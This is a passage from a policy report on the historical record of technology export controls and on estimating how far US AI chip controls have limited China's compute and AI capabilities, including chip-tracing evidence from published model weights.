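Nobody has established how much of the lag the controls caused. The National Academies also blamed Soviet secrecy, weak incentives to innovate, and managers who ignored new methods for fear of missing production quotas. The 1987 panel doubted that even an influx of Western technology would narrow the gap much while the West kept innovating, and thought that relying on outdated Western designs might have widened it. But the National Academies also argued that denying the Soviet Union technology made it pay for its own research, including dead ends it could have avoided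 by copying.

The controls also cost the United States about $9.3 billion in 1985, mostly in lost sales, according to an estimate cited by Wallerstein and Snyder, though the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) says a precise figure is hard to establish.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally supplied a Soviet shipyard with advanced milling machines and the computers to control them. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, and so quieter submarines. But the Soviets had started building quieter submarines before the machines arrived, and had learned from the Walker spy ring how easily the US Navy could hear the older ones. The machines probably helped, but nobody has been able to separate their effect from the other causes.

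The political effect is clearer. The news broke two months after a National Academies panel called for reform of the controls. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the news ended any serious consideration of loosening them during the Reagan administration. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

Tighter export controls would not have prevented the most damaging losses. Western intelligence officials told the National Academies that espionage was the Soviet Union's most valuable source of technology, ahead of diverted goods and legal purchases.

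### Missile programmes that ended and those that did not

Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) follows regional powers' missile programmes before and after the main suppliers founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. The regime's clearest success was against the Condor II, a missile Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. It was meant to carry about 500 kilograms for up to 1,000 kilometres, and it relied on European companies for engineering and parts. The project slowed as those companies withdrew. In 1988 American agents arrested people smuggling missile materials from California to Egypt, and Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s.

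Brazil gave up its plans for ballistic missiles and South Africa dismantled a long-range programme at about the same time. Both countries, along with Argentina, later joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. Controls made the missiles slower and more expensive to develop, but the governments' reasons for wanting them had also weakened. Argentina's new president wanted good relations with Washington, Brazil had returned to civilian rule, and South Africa's wars with its neighbours were over.

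Buyers with a supplier outside the regime did much better. North Korea got Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to copy them and sold the results to Iran, Syria and others. In 1998 Pakistan and Iran both tested missiles based on a larger North Korean design. In the 1980s, before making the pledges described earlier, China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of well over 2,000 kilometres. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) finds that the usual controls hardly affect poorer suppliers such as North Korea, though they may slow some of them. Daniel Salisbury notes that North Korea's missile programme has advanced greatly under an embargo on missile technology.

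India is a rare case where the length of a delay can be estimated. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, withdrew from a deal to teach India to make cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, but it still sold India seven finished engine stages. India flew satellites on those from 2001 and first succeeded with its own engine in January 2014. Withholding the manufacturing knowledge delayed India by up to two decades in that one technology, while the finished engines kept its launch programme going.

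### Nuclear supply

In *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, Gheorghe (2019) asks why there are nine nuclear-armed states when some analysts expected twenty-five or more. She explains the number by competition among suppliers. Unless suppliers form a cartel, they compete for customers, and a buyer refused by one can turn to another. She expects the great powers to restrain this trade best when one of them dominates, and worst when several compete intensely.

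Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* divides the history of the nuclear market into three periods: competitive until 1974, regulated until 1990, and tightly controlled from 1991 to 2014. China, India and Israel got important foreign help in the competitive period, while Brazil and Iraq later faced suppliers who had agreed to refuse such help. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes her prediction that the emerging world of several great powers is the most dangerous for supply controls.

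Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines nuclear weapons programmes that suppliers hinder without stopping. Pakistan's programme is an example. In 1978 France withdrew from a project to build Pakistan a plutonium extraction plant, so Pakistan put more effort into enriching uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose designs a Pakistani engineer had taken from the Netherlands. It had to buy the parts piecemeal, often through front companies. Pakistan still got the bomb, but slowly, which gave other governments years to discover the effort and try to persuade Pakistan to stop.

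R. Scott Kemp is more sceptical. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his view that policymakers rely too much on denying technology because they wrongly believe that most countries could not make nuclear fuel without buying the technology abroad. He bases this on early centrifuges, which small teams built with ordinary workshop tools. If he is right, most states without nuclear weapons have chosen not to build them, and suppliers deserve less credit than Gheorghe gives them. Koch's finding holds even if Kemp is right, since a control can delay a state that would eventually have succeeded.

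### Armed drones

The MTCR's strictest rule also applied to large drones such as the American Reaper, so the United States sold armed drones to very few allies. China, which was not a member, began exporting armed drones around 2011.

Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann tracked the spread of armed drones in *Who's Prone to Drone?*, using data on every country from 1994 to 2019. Before China entered the market, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. By 2019 about 18 more countries had them, and more than half of those had bought from China. Autocracies in particular became more likely to get them. American restraint limited the spread while the United States and Israel were almost the only makers, but it failed within a few years of China's entry.

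The Chinese drones were inferior substitutes. An American inspector general reported in 2019 that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully ready for use. But buyers who could not get a Reaper were comparing the CH-4 with having no armed drone.

Turkey wanted armed American drones, could not get them and built its own. Its best-known model carries too light a payload to fall under the strictest export rule. When Canada stopped supplying the drone's camera in 2020, Turkey switched to a domestic one. Parts were generally easy to find, and *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* shows that makers of drones used in the Ukraine war bought many foreign components on the open market. In July 2020 the United States decided to stop applying the strictest rule to slower drones, partly so that American companies could compete.

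### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States generally let companies export mass-market encryption only if the key was no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys. A machine that tests a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days. American customers could freely buy encryption with 128-bit keys, for which there are 2^88 times as many possibilities.

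The computer subpanel of the National Academies had already explained in 1991 that the rule would be hard to enforce, because anyone who bought one copy of a program could easily smuggle it or send it over a network. It wanted openly sold software decontrolled worldwide and warned that foreign encryption standards would otherwise leave American companies behind.

In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey that found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong methods that American companies could not freely export. The survey did not measure sales or test how well each product worked, but a buyer needs only one good program, and there was no prospect of 35 governments agreeing to stop the sales.

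In January 2000 the United States let companies export most retail encryption of any key length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Foreign competition was one reason, along with free-speech lawsuits and the needs of online commerce.

The controls may have achieved more than the survey suggests. Foreign users often kept the weak encryption that came with their browser, so American intelligence agencies may have read a good deal of traffic, though how much is secret. The controls also left a lasting security weakness, because many websites went on supporting the weak export keys for compatibility. In 2015, 15 years after the rule had gone, researchers showed that attackers could trick such sites into using those keys.

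### High-performance computers

Supercomputers seemed ideal for export controls. The 1991 subpanel classed them as "high-walls" products, which are large, made in small numbers by few companies, and dependent on the maker for service. It discussed safeguards that are again under debate for AI chips, including remote monitoring and a mechanism to shut a machine off after misuse.

The US supercomputer rules still had a threshold of 100 million calculations a second, which the subpanel expected desktop machines to pass in 1991. The number of sites to police would then have risen from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

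Officials repeatedly raised the limit on computer speed, which they measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in countries such as China, Russia and India could get without an individual licence.

| Date of the limit | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
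| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, which means that it doubled every 15 months on average:

6 years / log2(190,000 / 7,000) ≈ 1.26 years

Seymour Goodman, who chaired the 1991 subpanel, later helped the government look for a better way to set the threshold. His team asked how powerful a computer a determined buyer could get despite the controls, and how much computing power particular military tasks required. A threshold is useful only if it falls between those two levels. The power available to buyers despite the controls rose every year, especially once engineers learned to join ordinary computers into clusters, while the power required for many tasks stayed the same. In 1998, Congress's auditors objected that the government had not properly studied what rivals would do with the faster machines it was releasing.

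Controls meant to separate civilian from military buyers also failed in some important cases. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million over computers that had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. The upgrade eventually used a Chinese accelerator and was at least two years late. Another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest in 2016 using Chinese processors. Its designers had started work years before the ban, so the ban cannot explain their success, though it gave Chinese laboratories another reason to buy domestic chips.

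### Commercial satellites

After American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches in the 1990s, Congress moved commercial satellites to the stricter export rules for weapons. The change took effect in March 1999. By one widely quoted measure, the American share of world satellite sales fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to a little over 40% by the mid-2000s.

American manufacturers blamed the rules for their loss of market share. Licences took longer, and foreign customers disliked needing American approval for routine technical meetings. But the telecommunications crash of 2001 also cut demand, and European manufacturers merged and had government support. Market shares also vary widely because there are so few orders. In a year with ten orders, one contract accounts for ten percentage points. The controls probably caused some of the loss, but no study has established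 how much.

The European company Thales Alenia Space tried to avoid the rules by selling satellites with no American parts that were controlled as weapons, and several flew on Chinese rockets. It dropped the line after an American supplier admitted misclassifying some of the parts. The controls worked fairly well for the narrower aim of keeping Western satellites off Chinese rockets, because almost all satellite makers needed American components. China went on launching its own satellites and sold complete ones to Nigeria and Venezuela. In 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to the ordinary dual-use rules but kept the ban on sending them to China.

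### Comparing the cases

| Case | Suppliers outside the controls | Copyable or physical | Technical change | Unity of the coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom and Soviet computing | Few, and the neutrals partly cooperated | Physical, but designs leaked | Fast | Good on military goods, poor beyond them | Lag of 5 to 10 years persisted; share due to controls unknown |
| Missiles | Mainly North Korea and China | Physical | Slow | Good | Several programmes ended; buyers from outside suppliers succeeded |
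| Nuclear equipment | Several before 1975, fewer later | Physical, but centrifuge designs leaked | Slow | Improved after 1975 | Longer, costlier programmes; effect on the number of nuclear states disputed |
| Armed drones | China, Israel and later Turkey | Physical | Fast | Poor | About 18 more countries armed by 2019 |
| Encryption | 35 countries | Copyable | Fast | Poor | Most US limits dropped in 2000 |
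| High-performance computers | Few at the top, many below | Physical, but easy to cluster | Very fast | Fair, then poor after 1994 | Limit raised 27-fold in six years |
| Commercial satellites | Mainly European companies | Physical | Moderate | Poor | Chinese launches restricted; US market share fell for disputed reasons |

The number of capable outside suppliers predicts how well controls worked better than any other factor in the table. Encryption had the most such suppliers, and the controls on it failed most completely. Missile controls failed mainly where North Korea or China was selling. Coalition unity is harder to assess as a separate cause, because governments agree more easily when no outside supplier could make the sale instead.

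### What the record cannot show

States that never started a missile programme leave little evidence behind. Suppose 20 states could build a missile, controls persuade ten of them not to try, and six of the other ten succeed. A study of only active programmes would find a 60% success rate, although only 30% of the 20 states have missiles. But the available evidence would look the same if the first ten had never wanted missiles and the controls had no effect on their decisions.

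Demand changed along with supply in most of these cases. Argentina's missile program lost its suppliers and its political backing within a few years of each other. The tightest nuclear controls came after the Cold War, when the United States also had more power to reassure or punish a state considering nuclear weapons. There are too few cases to separate the effects of supply and demand statistically.

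Researchers also rarely have a comparison case. They cannot observe, for example, how the Soviet Union would have developed if it had been able to buy Western computers freely. *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, a press report on a 1988 study by the academies' research arm, does record the study's finding that controls had kept some technologies out of communist countries. India's cryogenic engine is more informative than most cases because Russia supplied finished engines and withheld only the means of making them. Intelligence agencies hold more evidence, but they release it selectively, often to support a policy.

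### What carries over to chips

CoCom's record suggests that chip controls can work despite a lot of smuggling, since Soviet agencies obtained thousands of controlled items and still did not catch up. It also supports the emphasis on chipmaking tools, because a leaked lithography machine matters far more than a leaked chip, just as a machine for grinding ball bearings mattered more than a ball bearing. In 1991 the National Academies recommended letting controls on most computers expire automatically, but not those on manufacturing equipment, because factories keep using old equipment for many years.

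The size of the Soviet lag is a poor guide to China's. One panel blamed much of the Soviet lag on secrecy and production quotas. Chinese chip designers and AI developers, by contrast, compete for customers, hire engineers trained abroad and read the same papers as their American rivals, so the panel's reasoning implies a far shorter lag in China.

The 1991 subpanel also proposed a test for products that are too widespread to control. A computer product becomes a commodity if it meets six of eight conditions, such as cumulative production of a million units, a price under $25,000, a volume under a cubic metre, and production in at least two countries outside the regime. An H100 probably meets six, failing only on price, if a chip costs $30,000, and on outside production, since China is the only outside country that makes anything similar in quantity. By this count the H100 should be uncontrollable,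 yet Chinese companies are short of such chips. The test gives the number of outside producers the same weight as the product's volume, but the comparison of cases suggests that the number of outside producers deserves far more weight.

The drone case shows how quickly that advantage can disappear. China could make armed drones in quantity as soon as it decided to sell them, whereas Huawei does not have enough memory chips to meet demand for its AI processors even at home. Once it can export in quantity, buyers in South-East Asia or the Gulf are likely to accept a worse chip, as Iraq accepted a worse drone. As with satellites, companies will also try to design their products without American parts if the foreign direct product rule loses them enough business.

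None of the older controls was designed to limit the total amount of a mass-produced good that a country could use. CoCom focused on particular machines in particular laboratories, and the supercomputer rules covered a few hundred sites. Soviet ministries also could not rent thousands of Western processors in a third country such as Malaysia. Western companies had little to lose because they sold very little directly to the Soviet Union, whereas China was a major market for Nvidia and ASML.

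### What carries over to weights

Encryption is the closest precedent for model weights, since both are easy to copy and foreign developers make good versions of both. The 2000 U.S. encryption rule largely freed published source code from export controls. Similarly, ECCN 4E091, the later export control entry for model weights, left out published weights.

A few good programmers could write a strong encryption program, which is why 35 countries had them. Only a small group of American and Chinese companies can train a leading AI model, so an agreement between their governments is at least conceivable, as it never was for encryption.

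A strong encryption method from 1999 protected data for many years, so delaying its spread by a few months achieved little. Model weights lose their value much faster, so the same delay can matter more for them.

Theft is probably a greater threat to controls on weights than to controls on chips, judging by the Soviet record. Soviet spies stole designs that Soviet factories could not turn into good products, so the country remained years behind even when a theft succeeded. Stolen weights are already a finished product, and the thief needs only the chips to run them.

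## Measuring whether the chip controls work

To judge the chip controls, a government needs to know how much compute China has, what share of the world's total that is, and how far China's best models trail the American ones. It also needs to estimate what those figures would have been without the controls. For compute, the effect is

effect of the controls = compute China would have had without them − compute it has

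Analysts can estimate the second term only roughly, and nobody can observe the first.

### What a strong model or a lag can show

A strong Chinese model shows that one company had enough compute to train it. The company may have bought its chips legally, as DeepSeek did with the H800s it used for V3. It may also have used most of its chips for one training run and have few left to serve customers. Laboratories with little compute can also keep up, according to Epoch AI, because researchers gossip, change jobs, reconstruct methods from public information, and try harder once a rival has shown that something works.

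A Chinese lag in AI does not prove that the controls work, because Chinese developers have much less money and might have trailed anyway. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in capital projects in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The controls may have caused some of this investment gap, since a company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to build data centres.

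### A compute account for China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) adds up four sources of Chinese compute. It measures them in H100 equivalents, converting each chip according to its top 8-bit speed.

| Source | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
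| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. About 700,000 of the Chinese-made total comes from two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C. That figure depends on the chips performing as Huawei claims, which outsiders have hardly tested.

One court case can change the smuggling estimate. When prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges in March 2026, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the higher estimate of 660,000 cited earlier, mostly because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. That figure would put China's total at about three million. Publicly alleged cases alone account for almost 300,000.

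Trade records offer a partial check on smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs offices can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large.

The estimates of rented capacity are the least certain. ChinaTalk started from known projects in South-East Asia and elsewhere, then scaled up to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. This seems mistaken for a single large site, because during training the chips exchange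 data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers in China mostly send instructions and read results.

A companion article from ChinaTalk also estimated about 2.8 million, working backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are running at a given moment, and the plausible range is 10% to 30%. If the total varies inversely with that share, it would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

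Official Chinese figures are lower. Tao reports that China had 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal to roughly 800,000 H100s at about 0.99 petaflops each. IDC's projection for the end of that year equals about 1.05 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million. The official figures may be lower partly because owners of smuggled chips have little reason to report them.

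### Comparing China with the United States

ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. If 70% of these are in the United States, in line with Epoch AI's customs data, the American total is about 14 million. The ratio between the American and Chinese totals depends on what the analyst counts.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. The large American cloud providers accounted for about 80%. The gap between the two countries is smaller when chips are counted by location or by who can use them.

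| What the comparison counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies own, without smuggling | 16 million | About 1 million | About 16 to 1 |
| Chips inside the country | 14 million | 1.8 to 2.0 million | 7 or 8 to 1 |
| Chips inside the country, plus China's rentals abroad | 14 million | 2.8 to 3.0 million | About 5 to 1 |

The last row slightly overstates the American figure because some of the chips China rents are in the United States. A government that wants to limit what Chinese developers can do should use this row despite the uncertainty about rentals. The second row would apply to a company that lost access to its rented chips.

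The gap in new supply has widened. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which reports Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new AI compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Controls may explain part of this rise, but very high spending by American companies also contributed. China's chips are also less powerful on average. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the compute, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

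China's capacity may also be more scattered. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer planning one huge training run cares more about the largest site it can use than about the country's total capacity.

Converting chips to H100 equivalents by processing speed understates China's ability to run models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s by processing speed but 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. A full account would report both measures.

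### What China might have had without the controls

Before the controls, China accounted for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Suppose that without the controls Chinese companies had obtained a fifth of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide, or four million, and China had made another half a million itself. China would then have 4.5 million instead of 2.8 million, so the controls would have cut its compute by almost 40%.

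The earlier illustration assumed that China's effective compute grows sixfold a year. On that assumption, the missing compute delays China in reaching a given capability by

ln(4.5 / 2.8) / ln 6 ≈ 0.26 years

or about three months. If China actually has 1.8 million H100 equivalents, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, the delay is six months. If it has 4.8 million, the top of the range, the controls have not reduced its compute at all.

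China's assumed one-fifth share is also open to dispute. Based on Goldman Sachs's spending figures, China would account for about 12% of the two countries' investment, and 12% of 20 million is only 2.4 million. But Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought any chip. The calculation also leaves out the controls on chipmaking tools and memory, whose effect should grow over time. Without those controls, Huawei might be making far more chips today.

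### The capability gap

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to. In April 2026 it evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that the model's capabilities lagged the frontier by about eight months.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from autumn 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The two figures are too close to show a clear narrowing of the gap.

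The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did find a narrower gap. Its estimate for the best open-weight models, given earlier, was four to seven months, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute compares open models with closed ones, though the leading open models it names are Chinese.

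In July 2026 two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. The other simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

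| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Network attack, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so six or seven times. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so an ordinary user would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks.

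The same model topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, NDTV reports. Someone could conclude from the leaderboard alone that China had caught up, or from ExploitBench alone that it was far behind. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practical work and guesses that it is about six months behind overall. He notes that its preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He also warns that "the months are denser now". When the frontier moves faster, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability.

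### How much of the gap compute explains

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a sixteenfold American lead in training compute should put China about 13 months behind. The measured lag is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

That conclusion depends heavily on the sixteenfold figure. If the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, as in the earlier calculations, a fivefold gap should produce a lag of

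13 × ln 5 / ln 16 ≈ 7.5 months

and a sevenfold gap one of nine months. With a fivefold gap, compute alone would nearly account for the measured lag of six and a half months, and distillation would have to explain only one. The comparison matters for policy. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by renting and smuggling chips, Washington should concentrate on those routes, but if they do it mainly by distillation, tighter chip controls will gain less than the sixteenfold figure implies.

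Distillation and rented chips probably both contribute. The available data don't show how much each contributes, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into each Chinese model or how many answers from foreign models its training data contained.

### What Chinese developers say

Several leading Chinese developers have complained of too little compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less.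 He said that serving customers used most of his team's resources, while American rivals could devote huge amounts of compute to research.

These statements are more convincing than most company claims about chips, since a developer gains little by telling customers that its model knows less. However, Liang and Lin had some reason to stress the shortage, because it makes their results more impressive. Their remarks also don't show how short of chips they would be without the controls, since American developers complain of shortages too.

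Other Chinese companies stress how well they manage with domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators. If more companies can do this, the controls on finished chips will matter less. But few developers disclose what hardware they train on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* checked the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. Among the notable laboratories, it found only one, Zhipu AI, that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

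### Tracing chips through published weights

American officials have accused particular companies of using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, one official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, believed to be in Inner Mongolia, and would probably remove the technical traces before release. In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of obtaining servers with the GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using more of them in Thailand. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports both allegations. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot unfounded. Neither official published technical evidence.

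UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looked for such evidence in the weights the companies had published. Its report, dated 12 November 2026, relies on a side effect of how training begins.

Before training, a program fills the model's weights with random numbers. An algorithm called Philox generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The program divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so where each number ends up depends on how many cores there are. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 cores for Hopper chips such as the H100, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

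Training changes most of a model's weights, but a few stay close to their original values. The group compared these with the numbers that different seeds and core counts would produce. The group tried about six trillion combinations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips:

- DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the B200 or B300.
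- DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the GB200 or GB300.

Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that the group checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. When the group ran the process on real chips, Soha reports, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them.

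This is strong evidence that someone used a Blackwell chip to create the starting weights, but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, which could have happened on other hardware. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the group as saying its findings do not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The chips might have been smuggled into China or rented abroad, and Tom's Hardware understood that such rentals were legal. Outside checking has also been limited. By 14 November, according to Soha, the public code covered only five sets of weights, and no outside team had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

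The group estimated that five training runs used about 12,000 Blackwells in total, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000, though it has little confidence in these figures. At two and a half H100s each, 12,000 Blackwells equal 30,000 H100s, or about 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China's compute. Controls that leak a few per cent can therefore still let through enough chips to train several leading models, if developers can gather those chips in one place. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* notes that the estimate covers only the final training runs. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

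The findings also show that leading Chinese developers preferred American chips to Huawei's when they could get them. The newest models examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carried traces of the older Hopper chips, so not every developer had access to Blackwell chips. The Hopper traces could have come from H800s, which were sold legally in 2023, or from smuggled H100s.

The technique could help test the November 2026 rule on remote access. The group estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. The new limit is about 330 B200s. If the rule works, fewer models that start training after February 2027 should carry Blackwell traces. But developers now know about the method, and they can leave a misleading trace by creating the starting weights on another chip, which takes very little computing.

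### Studies that try to isolate cause and effect

The best-known causal study of recent American export controls measures their effect on American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, New York Fed, 2024) compares American suppliers of Chinese companies targeted by the controls with similar American firms, before and after each restriction. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the controls.

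American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target. The study found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. The study gives a credible estimate of what such controls cost, but it does not measure how much compute or military capability China lost. It also covers restrictions on named companies. The same loss of Chinese customers would cost Nvidia less now, because the AI chip boom since 2023 has left it with more orders than it can fill.

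Research on Chinese innovation finds more effort but not necessarily better results. As described earlier, Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms increased research and development after the semiconductor controls. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei used patents to measure how much the two countries' technologies drew on each other. Where they drew on each other less, Chinese firms patented more but were less productive. This association predates the AI chip controls, so it cannot show what those controls caused, but it is a good reason not to treat a rise in Chinese chip patents as proof that the controls have backfired.

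China's own export controls provide a cleaner test of whether restrictions encourage substitutes. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese limits on rare-earth exports increased innovation and exports outside China in industries that use the metals. A similar response in Chinese chipmaking would not be surprising. How much it helps China depends on whether the substitutes work well enough, and memory remains the main obstacle to that.

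None of these studies estimates how much the AI chip controls have delayed Chinese models. The UnemploymentLabs findings suggest one way to try, which is to compare Chinese developers that had Blackwells with those that still used Hoppers. If newer chips matter a lot, models from the developers with Blackwells should have improved faster after they switched. The companies also differ in money and talent, so a researcher would have to compare each company's progress with its own earlier progress.

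### The "whack-a-chip" argument

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that controls focused on hardware were futile because Chinese companies got hold of restricted chips and also learned to do more with permitted ones. Their main example was Tencent, which ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. In their view, efficient software had eroded the advantage the United States had hoped to gain from better chips.

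One objection to the H20 example is that BIS had left the chip off its list. BIS can fix a badly drawn threshold, and it restricted the H20 for about three months in 2025. Better software also helps American developers, who can use the same methods on more chips.

Events since 2024 have supported the warning about evasion more than the conclusion that the controls are futile. Smuggling grew in 2025, Chinese companies rented large amounts of capacity abroad, and Blackwell traces have turned up in leading Chinese models. Yet the average lag has stayed at roughly half a year or more, and the American share of new compute has risen. The newest Tencent model examined still carried Hopper traces, and according to Tom's Hardware, the company recently made a deal with Oracle, an American cloud provider. The November rule targets large rentals of this kind.

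### Indicators for the next decision

Before the next striking model appears, officials should agree on what would change their minds about whether the controls work. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

The next table assumes that a government wants to cap China's compute and keep a lead of several months. The cause of a change matters as much as its size. If China's compute rises because of smuggling, better enforcement could help, but if it rises because Huawei has solved its memory problem, restricting Nvidia will mostly cost Nvidia sales. In the table, "Drop" refers only to the controls on finished chips, since the controls on tools and memory may still be useful after the chip controls have failed.

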